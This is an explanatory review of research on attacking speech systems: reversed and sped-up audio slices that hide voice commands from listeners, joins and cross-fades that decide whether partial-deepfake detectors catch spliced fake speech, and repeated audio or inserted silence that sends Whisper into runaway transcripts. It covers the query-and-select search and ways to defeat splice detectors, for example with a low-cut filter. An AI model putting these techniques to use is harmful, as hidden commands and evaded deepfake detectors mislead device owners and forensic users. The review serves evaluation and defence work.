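With four samples, the multipliers at $k=1$ are $1$, $-i$, $-1$ and $i$. The slice [1, 2, 3, 4] therefore gives $1-2i-3+4i=-2+2i$, and the reversed slice [4, 3, 2, 1] gives $4-3i-2+i=2-2i$. Both have strength $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83. The other frequencies match too:

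| Frequency $k$ | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [4, 3, 2, 1] | Strength of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 + 2i | 2 − 2i | 2.83 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 − 2i | 2 + 2i | 2.83 |

The same holds for a slice of any length. If $R$ is the transform of the reversed slice, then

$$R(k)=e^{2\pi i k/N}\,\overline{X(k)}.$$

The bar flips the sign of the imaginary part and the factor in front has size one, so neither affects the strength. A model that used only the magnitude spectrum of exactly this slice could not distinguish the forward and reversed versions.

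### Choosing the worst version that still works

The attacker starts with a clean recording that the target recogniser transcribes correctly. Software then produces one edited version for each combination of slice length, speed and high-tone strength. The attacker sends these to the recogniser, discards those it mistranscribes and keeps the worst-sounding of the rest.

Commercial systems limit or charge for queries, so the search has to be short. Abdullah and colleagues suggest ten versions, with slice lengths starting at 1 ms and rising in steps of 0.5 ms. At least one of the ten nearly always worked.

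Attackers can run a finer search when the recogniser is on their own computer. Some words can be distorted more than others and still be recognised, so the researchers edited each word separately and joined the versions in every possible combination. Ten versions of each word in "turn on the computer" make 10,000 recordings.

The paper's best-known figure is about 20,000 recordings that the systems transcribed correctly. They came from only a dozen phrases, most two to four words long, and because of this multiplication, many may have been recombinations of the same edited words.

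There was no accepted measure of how bad a recording sounds, so the researchers assumed that shorter slices, higher speeds and stronger high tones always sound worse. They used this assumption to cut the 20,000 down to fewer than ten. They suggest that the attacker listen to those and pick one.

### Twelve systems, and seven through the air

The targets were ten speech recognisers and two systems that identify a speaker by voice. Seven of the twelve were commercial services, including those of Google, IBM and Microsoft. The other five ran locally and included Sphinx and Kaldi, which used older statistical methods, and two versions of DeepSpeech.

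The paper reports a 100% success rate for every phrase, meaning that the search found at least one working version of each phrase for each system tested. This rate is weak evidence of how often a given edit works. One recogniser could not transcribe any of the chosen commands, so the researchers used phrases from its training recordings instead.

The speaker tests mattered because some assistants check who is talking before carrying out a command. The researchers trained Microsoft's identification service on 16 voices and attacked six of them with ten edited recordings each. They also tested Microsoft's verification service with six people. Both services matched every edited recording to the right speaker. An attacker would still need a recording of the victim's voice to edit.

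For seven recognisers, the researchers then played the commands through a loudspeaker on a conference table and recorded them with a microphone a foot away. A phrase counted as a success only if the recogniser transcribed every word correctly.

| Recogniser | Shortest slice used | Recordings transcribed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 3.36 ms | 4 of 4 |
| Google | 1.47 ms | 4 of 4 |
| Houndify | 1.00 ms | 3 of 4 |
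| IBM | 2.42 ms | 3 of 4 |
| Mozilla DeepSpeech | 2.00 ms | 15 of 15 |
| Kaldi with a neural network | 1.00 ms | 4 of 4 |
| Wit.ai | 1.94 ms | 2 of 4 |

That is 35 of 39 recordings, but the rows are not quite comparable. The researchers tested Mozilla's recogniser on 15 randomly chosen recordings, and most of the others on the most distorted recording of each phrase. Kaldi, the only recogniser whose commands were also sped up (to as much as 300%), transcribed none of its recordings at first, and got its perfect score after the researchers switched to less distorted ones.

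In all of these tests, the researchers fed the microphone's recording to the recogniser as a file instead of playing the sound to a finished voice assistant. They left wake words such as "OK Google" out of the phrases because assistants are especially sensitive to their own wake words, and including them would have made the attack look stronger than it was.

### Does the explanation hold at these lengths?

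The paper argues that recognisers receive almost the same input from a reversed command as from the original. But its proof covers only a single slice, and each of its 20 ms frames holds 20 slices of 1 ms, or about six of 3.36 ms.

Reversing each slice can change the spectrum of the whole frame, as an example with six samples shows. Reversing [0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0] in slices of two gives [1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0]. The magnitudes at the first four frequencies change from 2, 1.73, 1 and 0 to 2, 0, 2 and 0. Each slice keeps its own magnitude spectrum, but the frame loses the second frequency and the third doubles in strength.

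For a steady tone of frequency $f$ and slices of duration $T$, the energy moves to the frequencies

$$\left|\frac{k}{T}-f\right|,\qquad k=0,\pm1,\pm2,\ldots$$

with the largest shares going to those nearest $f$. Take a tone of 700 Hz, close to the lowest formant of the vowel in "father". With slices of 1 ms, about 57% of its energy moves to 300 Hz and 25% to 1,300 Hz, and only about 5% stays in place. The vowel in "see" has its lowest formant near 300 Hz. With slices of 3.36 ms the damage is milder, and about three quarters of the energy lands near 790 Hz.

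The paper's results also count against its explanation. No recogniser transcribed anything with slices shorter than 1 ms. If reversal left the model's input almost unchanged, there would be no reason for this limit. The limit would make sense if shorter slices moved energy further from its original frequencies, until the vowels became hard to tell apart.

The recognisers probably used a blurred spectrum with its timing intact. Reversing a 1 ms slice moves no sound by more than 1 ms, so the order of the sounds and the rise and fall of loudness survive. Recognisers also pool neighbouring frequencies, which hides some of the smaller shifts. That may be enough for them to transcribe a short command made of common words, especially when the attacker can discard every version that fails.

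Abdullah and colleagues also report that if a recogniser transcribed a command at one slice length, it transcribed it at every longer one. This can only be true over a narrow range of lengths, since recognisers fail when much longer slices are reversed. Ng and Lee found that errors fell as slices grew from 5 to 20 ms, which fits the claim, but they did not test the shorter slices that the attack mostly uses.

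### Could people understand the commands?

A hidden command fails if the device's owner understands it. Abdullah and colleagues relied on published research on hearing instead of running a listening test. They took this research to show that people perceive discontinuous sound as noise and that loud high tones draw attention away from speech. They also compared spectrograms of their recordings with those of Carlini and colleagues, and put the audio online for readers to judge.

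The 2019 paper explains why it did not include a listening test. Carlini and colleagues had paid online workers to transcribe their hidden commands, but according to the paper, such a test does not control for age, first language, hearing or equipment, and a small study of its own would amount to anecdotes. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, describes the same problem across the field, which has no agreed measure of whether people can understand a recording. The usual measure for altered images, the size of the numerical change, is a poor guide for audio because a small change to a waveform can sound jarring.

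These are good arguments for a more careful listening test, but they do not show that people failed to understand the commands. The victims of a real attack would also differ in age, hearing and first language, so an uncontrolled sample of listeners is not obviously the wrong one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes user studies as the most direct way to measure whether people notice an attack. It ranks noise-like recordings as the easiest type to notice, since the victim can hear something playing.

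The slices in the over-the-air test were 1 to 3.36 ms long, below the 5 to 50 ms range in which people follow reversed speech easily. The attack could therefore work, but this has not been established because few researchers have tested people on slices this short. According to Ng and Lee, many listening studies begin at 20 ms.

Listeners could plausibly fail to understand speech reversed in some slices shorter than 5 ms. Reversing a slice of one sample changes nothing, so speech must become intelligible again at the very shortest lengths, and the researchers' rule for picking the worst recording, that shorter slices always sound worse, must fail at some point. Any dip in understanding would lie between one sample and 5 ms. The energy shifts calculated above would be a good explanation for one, since the ear also separates sound by frequency. Adolfi and colleagues call the human curve for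 reversed speech "complicated".

The attacker also needs machines to keep transcribing correctly at the slice lengths where people fail, and the same shifts in energy affect both. Adolfi and colleagues found that, on average, recognisers follow the human curve closely. But a hidden-command attacker needs only one recording that a machine transcribes and people can't follow.

The evidence that people can't understand the commands is stronger when the attacker also speeds them up. Ghitza and Greenberg's listeners struggled with triple-speed speech even without reversal, though a familiar command might be easier to follow than the unpredictable sentences they heard. In the over-the-air test, only the commands for Kaldi were both reversed and sped up. The other six recognisers received commands altered by reversal alone, and the evidence that people can't understand these is weakest.

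An inexpensive experiment could settle this by playing the selected recordings once each to people who don't know the phrases, asking them to write down what they hear, and scoring them and the recognisers in the same way. Some listeners should be busy with another task, as the victim in the attack scenario would be, because someone who is cooking, for example, may miss a command that an attentive listener would catch.

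### Defences, and what later tests found

Abdullah and colleagues considered several defences and tested one, voice activity detection, which finds the speech in a recording and drops the rest. If the detector mistook a hidden command for noise, the command would never reach the recogniser. They ran a standard detector on 36 of their recordings, and it located the speech correctly in all of them, so it offers no protection. The result also shows that the edited recordings are still enough like speech for a fairly simple program to detect, though it does not show whether a person could make out the words.

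They expected little from training a separate classifier to detect attacks, because it would sometimes reject real commands and annoy users. They also argued against changing the recogniser's signal processing, which could reduce its accuracy. They argued that such a change would not help anyway, citing Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which they said uses no predefined signal processing. Yet the same paper describes DeepSpeech as working from spectrograms, so its failure is weak evidence about a recogniser that takes in raw waveforms.

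Training on edited commands is another option. At slice lengths of 1 to 3 ms, the edited and original recordings give the model different features, so it could in principle learn to tell them apart. *SoK* argues that this training is unlikely to work because the recordings look alike by the time they reach the model, which would be a strong objection if the features matched.

The defence that the 2019 paper called most promising checks whether the sound came from a loudspeaker, regardless of the words. Loudspeakers produce energy between 20 and 60 Hz, below the range of most voices. In *SoK*'s review of such detectors, one works only within 6 cm and others have no stated range, but one based on low frequencies worked at 5 metres, even against attackers who knew about it. Checking for a loudspeaker would not help against a file sent directly to a recogniser, and it would cause problems for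 a household that plays legitimate commands through a loudspeaker.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, repeated the reversal and speed attacks against systems that identify speakers. For the reversal attack, they started with 1 ms slices and lengthened them by 0.5 ms at a time, up to 10 ms, until the system recognised the speaker. The reversal attack succeeded 96.1% of the time. Processing these recordings first as a defence, for example by compressing them as MP3 files, reduced the success rate to between 23.3% and 89.9%, depending on the method. When the attacker repeated the search with the defence in place, the success rate rose to between 53.8% and 96.5%.

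Those last figures probably overstate the danger. Attackers get past a defence by using longer slices, and the search allowed lengths at which people easily understand reversed speech. Chen and colleagues' table counts such a recording as a success even if every listener can follow it, although a defence that forces the attacker to use intelligible speech has achieved much of its purpose. The experiment also scored only whether the system named the right speaker, so it does not show whether a speech recogniser would still have transcribed the words correctly.

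Other researchers have built on the idea of speeding up commands. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a survey, describes an attack that combines fast speech with altered speech sounds. The attack turned up to 96 of 100 commands into working adversarial ones, and all 18 commands chosen for an over-the-air test worked.

No published work appears to repeat the 2019 reversal attack on recognisers from 2025 or 2026, or on audio language models. Many current systems still start from a spectrogram with frames of about 25 ms, so reversed slices would shift energy in their input in much the same way, but how they would respond is harder to predict. Abdullah and colleagues blamed Kaldi's initial failures on training data with too little noise. If they were right, a recogniser trained on noisier, more varied speech should let an attacker distort commands more heavily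 and still have them transcribed.

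## Joins and cross-fades: when the seam decides the output

Fading the joins made no difference to the speech recognisers in the 2022 sweep, but a join can determine the output of a spoofing detector. Joins matter most in partly faked speech, where a forger replaces a word or phrase in a real recording with a synthetic imitation of the same voice. For example, changing "I agree" to "I disagree" takes less than a second of synthetic sound.

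*An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) introduced PartialSpoof, an English collection of partly faked recordings. Detectors trained on wholly synthetic speech did much worse on it, while detectors trained on partly faked speech coped with both kinds. The likely reason, according to *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures* (2022), is that many detectors pool their evidence over the whole recording, so a short fake hardly affects the final score. The survey *Partially Edited Audio* (2026) still considers training data more important than model design.

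In this kind of training data, the fakes contain joins and the real recordings do not, so a detector can score well by detecting joins and ignoring the voice. Such a detector might miss a fake with smoother joins or flag a real recording that someone has edited.

Most of the studies below report an equal error rate. A threshold on the detector's score separates "real" from "fake". The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of real recordings labeled fake equals the percentage of fake recordings labeled real. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

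### What a cut does to the spectrum

The click at a hard cut has energy at every frequency. *Analyzing the Impact of Splicing Artifacts in Partially Fake Speech Signals* (Negroni, Salvi and colleagues, 2024) shows that even joining a pure tone to a copy of itself produces such a click if the copy is louder or starts at a different point in its cycle.

For a simple jump of height $h$ between two level stretches of sound, at a sampling rate $f_s$, the strength at frequency $f$ is

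$$|J(f)|=\frac{h}{2\sin(\pi f/f_s)}.$$

The magnitude spectrum of a jump of height $h$ falls as frequency rises but never reaches zero. At 8,000 Hz, the top of the usual range, it is still $h/2$. Speech has little energy near that frequency or below about 60 Hz, so the jump stands out at both ends of the range.

A linear cross-fade over $L$ samples turns the jump into a ramp and multiplies its strength by

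$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi fL/f_s)}{L\,\sin(\pi f/f_s)}\right|.$$

With a 10 ms fade ($L=160$), at most about 3% of the jump survives at 1,000 Hz, which is why the click disappears, but 86% survives at 30 Hz. A 50 ms fade leaves 21% at 30 Hz. So a fade that sounds perfect can still leave a trace at frequencies people barely hear.

Overlap-add, the other common way to smooth a join, amounts to a cross-fade with a curved slope. It multiplies the end of one slice by the falling half of a bell-shaped curve and the start of the next by the rising half, then adds them where they overlap.

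### A test that ignores the voice

Negroni and colleagues used this trace to build a detector with no neural network. It takes a narrow frequency band that contains almost no speech, averages its level in decibels in each frame, and subtracts the lowest of these averages from the highest. A large difference suggests a join.

The test was run on PartialSpoof and on HAD, a Mandarin collection in which synthetic keywords replace real ones. PartialSpoof's joins had been smoothed with overlap-add and waveform alignment, but its source recordings are nearly silent below 80 Hz, so nothing there masks what remains of a jump. The test had an equal error rate of 6.16% on PartialSpoof using frequencies below 60 Hz, and 7.36% on HAD using frequencies above 7,960 Hz. The PartialSpoof rate is slightly lower than those of two published neural networks, 6.19% and 6.33%, but a detector based on wav2vec reached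 0.49%.

The researchers chose the frequency band separately for each collection by experiment, so the test would probably do worse on recordings from an unknown source. But a method built without any knowledge of voices should not be able to separate real speech from fake this well. A detector trained on these collections could learn the same shortcut.

To see how much smoothing helps a forger, the researchers made 1,200 new splices at each of five overlap-add lengths, always joining real to synthetic speech during a silence. The table shows how often the test ranks a random spliced recording above a random real one; guessing would give 50%. For the middle column, they added faint, inaudible noise below 80 Hz. For the last, they filtered out the lowest frequencies.

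| Overlap-add window | Smoothing only | With low-frequency noise | With low frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 98.0% | 70.5% | 56.0% |
| 32 ms | 96.2% | 62.1% | 55.3% |
| 64 ms | 91.9% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| 128 ms | 88.3% | 55.8% | 55.7% |
| 256 ms | 89.0% | 54.3% | 56.0% |

Smoothing alone helps little. Even the longest fade, which should remove most of the jump, leaves the test at 89%, perhaps because the two source recordings have different levels of background sound in the quiet band, which no fade can change. A low-cut filter, which many audio editors include, defeats the test at every fade length. Splices made from a newer speech collection that lacks the quiet band also defeat it, averaging 57% with no noise or filter. The researchers also tried ordinary cross-fades but reported figures only for overlap-add, which they found the most effective.

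### Seam or synthetic voice?

Trained detectors could be using the seam, the voice or both. Negroni and colleagues trained four detectors on PartialSpoof and tested them with and without the lowest frequencies. Removing those frequencies hardly affected two of them. The other two, which take detailed frequency data as input, did much worse, with equal error rates rising from 2% to 27.2% and from 0.6% to 43.2%. Both recovered much of their accuracy when retrained on filtered speech, so the recordings contain other evidence that the detectors had not needed before retraining.

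This is good evidence of a shortcut, but the filter also produced a kind of sound that was absent from the detectors' training data, which may explain some of the drop in performance. It also removed only the lowest frequencies of the seam, so the two unaffected detectors might be relying on the rest.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?*, instead used Grad-CAM, which estimates from a network's gradients how much each moment of a recording contributed to the output. In detectors trained on partly faked speech, the joins contributed most, while detectors trained on wholly synthetic speech relied more on differences between the real and synthetic voices. *WeDefense* (2026), a toolkit for detecting fake audio, repeated the analysis on another detector for partly faked speech and again found that the joins contributed most.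 But Grad-CAM doesn't change the recording, so we can't tell from either result whether the detector would have missed the fake if the join had been better.

Some researchers deliberately design detectors to look for the seam. *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* (2026) first finds the boundaries and then classifies the pieces between them. At a resolution of 20 ms, its best single boundary finder had an equal error rate of 0.09% on HAD and 3.71% on PartialSpoof, and combining several finders lowered the PartialSpoof rate to 2.49%. These results are excellent, but even a test that needs no training can find the joins in both collections. The survey *Manipulated Regions Localization For Partially Deepfake Audio* (2025) warns that such methods are prone to fail when a forger deliberately hides the joins.

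### Does a smoother join hide a fake?

*LlamaPartialSpoof* (Luong, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of joining methods. A language model rewrote sentences from English audiobooks, six speech synthesisers spoke the new versions, and software spliced the changed words into the original recordings in three ways: a hard cut, overlap-add, and a cross-fade of 30 to 80 ms, with its length and one of five curves chosen at random. The researchers trained the same kind of detector on different collections and measured its equal error rate on each type of join.

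| Training data | Hard cut | Cross-fade | Overlap-add |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof | 15.4% | 15.2% | 13.9% |
| HAD | 32.7% | 47.2% | 37.9% |
| AV-Deepfake1M (altered videos) | 54.9% | 49.0% | 54.1% |
| These three together | 21.8% | 24.5% | 24.2% |
| ASVspoof 5 (wholly synthetic speech) | 35.1% | 34.3% | 28.6% |

Cross-fading instead of cutting raises the error rate of the detector trained on HAD by 14.5 points, almost to chance, but that detector was already poor. For the best detector, trained on PartialSpoof, a cross-fade is no harder to detect than a hard cut, and overlap-add, the method used to make PartialSpoof, is the easiest of the three to detect. A join seems more likely to escape detection when it is unlike those in the training data, and that join may not be the smoothest one.

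The type of join has a similarly small effect on a newer detector. According to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's report on its own model, the model catches 77.3% of fakes with hard cuts, 75.9% of those with cross-fades and 71.9% of those with overlap-add. The choice of synthesiser matters more, as the model catches between 66.3% and 88.6% of fakes depending on which synthesiser was used.

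Smoothing a join can make inserted synthetic speech easier to detect. *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared raw joins with joins smoothed over 50 ms in real recordings with synthetic speech inserted. A detector that scores each 20 ms of sound missed 8.98% of the synthetic material with raw joins and 7.18% with smoothed ones. In a follow-up with 200 cases from LlamaPartialSpoof, smoothing cut the share missed by about 8 percentage points. A second version of the detector, which scores whole speech sounds, missed slightly more with smoothed joins in the main test (14.76%, up from 13.12%). These detectors had been trained on PartialSpoof, so smoothed joins may have resembled their training data more closely.

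The researchers did not search for a join that fools the detector in any of these experiments. Luong and colleagues drew their fades at random and do not break down the results by fade length or curve. No published study seems to optimise a cross-fade as an attack, so the figures describe typical fades. A forger who can query a detector could try dozens of fades on one recording and keep the most effective one, but the success rate of that attack is unknown.

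Two other studies, often used as evidence that detectors depend on rough joins, changed more than the joins. In *HQ-MPSD*, Li, Alber and colleagues (2025) cut halfway between words, matched the loudness and tone of the slices, and faded each join over 30 ms. Two detectors trained on PartialSpoof had equal error rates of 51.38% and 57.47% on the English part, no better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the missing seams. But their recordings also came from a different synthesiser, and many had added echo and background noise. Any of these differences could defeat a detector trained on clean speech from older systems.

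One of the two failed detectors is TDAM, from Li's own group. *Frame-level Temporal Difference Learning for Partial Deepfake Speech Detection* (2025) argued that TDAM does not depend on boundaries, because it also works on wholly synthetic speech, which has none. That may be right, and the failure on HQ-MPSD may have had other causes. When TDAM was trained on HQ-MPSD's English recordings, its error rate in English was only 0.29%, so the careful joins had not made the fakes undetectable. In the seven other languages, its error rate was between 27% and 37%.

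In *Detecting the Undetectable*, Huang, Kuo and colleagues (2025) avoided cuts by using infilling, in which a speech model regenerates the recording with new words that fit the sound on either side. Seventeen listeners found these edits harder to spot than cut-and-paste ones. A detector trained on cut-and-paste fakes classified 99.6% of recordings correctly when tested on the same kind of fake, but 86.8% when the fakes were infilled.

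Infilling leaves its own trace because even the unchanged words pass through a vocoder, which turns a spectrogram back into sound. When the researchers passed the real recordings through the same vocoder, accuracy fell to 69.6%. A detector trained on infilled fakes and these resynthesised real recordings did much better, scoring 91.7% on cut-and-paste fakes and 99.3% on infilled ones. A detector can evidently learn to recognise fakes without a seam, although this one had little success on edits from speech models that were not in its training data.

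### Real recordings that someone has edited

Podcasters cut out coughs and broadcasters shorten interviews, which leaves joins between two pieces of real speech. Su and colleagues tested such joins by inserting 400 ms of a speaker's real speech into another real recording of the same speaker, in 500 cases with 48 speakers. The detector's false-alarm rate rose from 2.89% on unedited speech to 25.63% on the edited recordings, even though they contained no synthetic sound.

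Adding splices of both kinds to the training data, real into real and synthetic into real, brought the false alarms down to 5.48% but raised the share of synthetic material missed from 8.98% to 22.31%. Both figures depend on the threshold. With a stricter threshold, set to allow 1% false alarms on ordinary development data, the training cut the extra false alarms caused by editing from 8.48 to 1.06 percentage points and raised misses only slightly, from 33.90% to 35.01%. The retrained detector also ranked synthetic inserts above real ones more reliably. The training therefore seems to have helped it tell the two apart, and much of the rise in misses came from keeping the old threshold. At the stricter threshold, however, the detector misses about a third of the synthetic material with or without the extra training.

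Detectors can react to joins even if they were never trained on partly faked speech. In *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, Chen and Koppisetti (2026) joined pairs of real recordings and gave them to seven detectors trained on wholly synthetic speech. Three of the seven scored the stretches around the join as more fake than the rest. For one of them, Alethia, a join in podcast speech multiplied the odds of "fake" by about a hundred. The researchers work at Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, and Koppisetti helped to develop Alethia.

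In the podcast test, the real recordings contained joins and the synthetic ones did not, which also reversed the usual arrangement. All seven detectors did worse than guessing. Sensitivity to joins may be part of the reason, although two of the worst performers were not among the three detectors that responded to the join.

However, a join doesn't always make speech look fake. In a *WeDefense* plot of how one detector groups recordings, speech built entirely from short pieces of real recordings sits among the real speech. Other harmless edits also cause false alarms. *Proteus* (2026) tested combinations of ordinary processing, such as volume control and MP3 compression, on a commercial detector, and the hundred largest score changes all came from real recordings.

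Someone who wants to discredit a genuine recording can make a small cut and publish the result so that a detector labels it fake. Whether that label is wrong depends on what the detector is supposed to detect. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) notes that a forger can splice together words from several real recordings of one person without using a synthesiser. A court would want to know about those joins, but it would be false to label the recording "AI-generated".

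## Repeated sounds and runaway transcripts

A join affects a few frames, but repeating a slice can change most of a recording. When speech is repeated, some recognisers output a word many more times than the speaker said it, and others omit the repeated speech. Recognisers also output fluent sentences for recordings of traffic or an empty room, for some of the same reasons. Most of the evidence concerns Whisper, whose large-v3 version still gets about 4.6 million downloads a month, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*.

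### How a transcript fails to end

At each step, Whisper's decoder gives a probability to every token, including the end token, which finishes the transcript. Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. Suppose the transcript so far is "stop stop stop", and the decoder gives another "stop" a probability of 60% and the end token 40%. Greedy decoding picks "stop". At the next step the audio is the same and the text is nearly the same, so the probabilities hardly change, and the software keeps picking "stop" until the transcript reaches its maximum length. If the software drew tokens at random according to these probabilities, it would add only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 more copies on average.

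Normally the sound breaks this cycle. New speech sounds make new words more likely, and once the speech ends, the end token becomes the most likely choice. Repeating a slice of audio weakens this effect because the copies are hard to tell apart. Text-only language models can also go wrong when a prompt repeats a word. In silence or background noise, no sound favours any particular word, so the output depends mostly on patterns in the training text. Whisper, for example, often outputs "thank you for watching" when nobody has said it.

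Whisper's decoder seems to contain the information it would need to stop. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the decoder's internal values, using 400 speech and 400 non-speech recordings. The classifiers separated the two perfectly at layers 10 to 28, even though the researchers had concentrated on non-speech recordings that Whisper transcribes as coherent words. The speech and non-speech recordings came from different collections, so differences in recording conditions may have made the task easier.

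The same researchers looked for the source of loops in 102 recordings prone to them. Switching off a single cross-attention head, one of many units through which the decoder takes in the encoded sound, reduced repetition by 78.1%. This fits the idea that loops begin when attention stops moving forward, though other heads might cause loops in other recordings.

### Five seconds of speech, 500 characters of text

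Speech models produced runaway transcripts before Whisper existed. In *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances*, Keung, Niu and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder-decoder on LibriSpeech's audiobooks and tested it on British conversations taped on portable recorders in the early 1990s. They used 39,323 excerpts of 5 to 15 words, none longer than 15 seconds. The model produced at least 200 characters for 170 of them, and more than 500 for some five-second recordings.

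An older type of recogniser, which processes the recording frame by frame, was trained on the same audiobooks and produced no transcript of that length. In one excerpt, a speaker said "representation what it is anyway proposal representation", and the encoder-decoder produced "fishin" followed by a long string of "hm" and "hu". Its attention weights moved repeatedly over the same stretch near the end of the recording, much as attention weights did in Chorowski and colleagues' joined recordings.

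Another research group's encoder-decoder produced 200 characters or more for 95 of the excerpts, and a CTC model did so for 34. CTC therefore doesn't prevent over-long transcripts, but it limits their length to one label per time step. In a recording of 10 to 15 seconds, 200 characters is 13 to 20 per second, not far above the rate of ordinary speech.

Part of the problem lay in how the software chose among candidate transcripts. It started from a transcript's log-probability, the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Every extra token lowers this sum, which favours short transcripts. To compensate, the software divided the log-probability of a transcript with $|Y|$ tokens by

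$$\left(\frac{5+|Y|}{6}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, a ten-token transcript with a log-probability of −10 has a divisor of 2.5 and a score of −4. Adding 100 copies of "hu", each with a probability of 90%, lowers the log-probability to about −20.5 but raises the divisor to about 19.2. The score improves to about −1.1, so the software ranks the transcript with the repeated "hu" above the original.

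Reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 cut the number of over-long transcripts from 170 to 11 but raised the word error rate on LibriSpeech from 4.7% to 6.7%. Keung and colleagues had more success with a second network that predicted the transcript's correct length from the audio. Cutting off every transcript at 1.3 times the predicted length left 10 over-long transcripts and did not change the LibriSpeech error rate, although shortening a loop does not recover the words the recogniser missed.

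### Counting the repeats

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* tests repetition using 1,440 clips that each repeat a unit of speech a set number of times. For each clip, it divides the number of repeats in the transcript by the number in the recording. The 95th percentile of this ratio, which only the worst 5% of clips exceed, was 1.00 for large-v3 and 18.3 for turbo, a version with four decoder layers instead of 32. At a ratio of 18.3, a word spoken eight times appears about 146 times in the transcript. Two versions that the Malaysian group Mesolitica had retrained for Malay reached 55.0 and 73.3.

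The ratio of 1.00 means that large-v3 rarely writes too many repeats, but it could still write too few. One of the Malay versions wrote nothing at all for 58.0% of the clips, yet on its worst 5% of clips it wrote at least 55 times too many repeats. If a score penalised only extra repeats, a model that never writes anything would get full marks, and if it penalised only missing speech, the 146 copies would not count as an error.

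Word error rate penalises both missing speech and extra repeats, but its average can mislead. For a recording of one word spoken eight times, an empty transcript scores 100% and 146 copies score 1,725%, so a few loops can outweigh hundreds of ordinary mistakes. One Malay version had a word error rate of 60.7% on real Malaysian speech, which falls to 33.9% without the 1% or so of clips in which it wrote the same token at least six times in a row. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues also note in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* that word and character error rates often fail to reveal invented text. Reporting the share of clips with missing speech separately from the share with extra repeats avoids much of this confusion.

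An attacker can try many clips and keep the most effective one, so the worst 5% of clips matter more in an attack than the typical clip. No published study seems to have searched for the slice, length and number of repeats that work best.

The tests also ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's own software. Repetitive text compresses to a very small size, so that software can check how well a transcript compresses and, if it looks like a loop, transcribe the audio again with more randomness. Turbo might therefore do better in OpenAI's software than it did in these tests. The figures are more relevant to vLLM, a program companies use to run models on servers, because it lacks the compression check.

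Repeated sounds also occur in unedited audio when people stutter. Sridhar and Wu, in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, transcribed 2,621 three-second podcast clips with two versions of Whisper. Large-v2 output invented text for 22.6% of the clips with repeated sounds and 3.3% of the fluent ones. For large-v3, the rates were 6.9% and 0.9%. When one speaker stuttered at the start of "all to", large-v3 output "oh" well over a hundred times.

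But large-v3 was worse than large-v2 at preserving repeated words. It turned "which is which is terrible which is" into "which is terrible which is terrible", and it reduced a stuttered "just" to a single word, while large-v2 wrote "j-j-j-j-j-just". A tendency to tidy up repetition may partly explain why large-v3 rarely wrote too many repeats in the 1,440-clip test. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the researchers ran large-v2 through OpenAI's online service and large-v3 through other software.

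### Missing sound and added silence

Removing sound can also start a loop. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) edited recordings from Fair-Speech, a collection of about 26,470 short recordings of American speakers. The harshest version of one edit replaced 30% of each recording with silence, spread over several chunks. The table shows the results for six of the nine recognisers. The last four use a language model as the decoder and differ in how strongly they compress the sound before passing it to the decoder.

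| Recogniser | Word error rate, unedited | Word error rate, 30% silenced | Inserted words | Share of insertions in loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 11.5% | 57.8% | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.8% | 36.8% | 10,365 | 35% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (light compression) | 4.7% | 33.9% | 1,353 | 3% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B (medium) | 6.6% | 35.8% | 4,552 | 30% |
| Granite Speech 2B (heavy) | 9.0% | 43.4% | 7,689 | 49–57% |
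| Granite Speech 8B (heavy) | 8.0% | 38.4% | 10,187 | 49–57% |

Whisper small inserted about two words per recording, most of them in loops, while Qwen3-ASR inserted about one word per 20 recordings. Less than 2% of the insertions from a wav2vec 2.0 model trained with CTC were in loops, as expected from its design, but it made other mistakes and its word error rate was still 58.9%.

Ginjala and colleagues conclude that heavy compression brings the loops back even when the decoder is a full language model. The table fits this, but the recognisers also differed in training data, and nobody has varied the compression alone in one model.

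Added silence does less damage overall, and its effect depends on the recogniser. The researchers inserted a pause lasting 25, 50 or 75% of the recording's length at a random point. Error rates hardly changed for Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, but rose almost in proportion to the pause's length for Whisper and Granite.

The effect also depends on who is speaking. In a second collection, the longest pause raised large-v3's word error rate for speakers from England from 7.7% to 30.4%. For speakers with Indian accents, the same edit lowered it from 19.2% to 14.5%. Large-v3 often invented text for these speakers even without an edit, and the pause apparently interrupted some of those inventions. An attacker therefore can't count on silence to cause an error. (A short learned sound can have the opposite effect and make Whisper write nothing.)

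*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that the rate of invented text also varied with clip length. After running large-v3 on more than 300,000 clips without speech, the researchers cropped or joined clips to lengths between 1 and 30 seconds. Whisper pads shorter inputs to 30 seconds with digital silence, so cropping a clip also increases the amount of silence the model receives.

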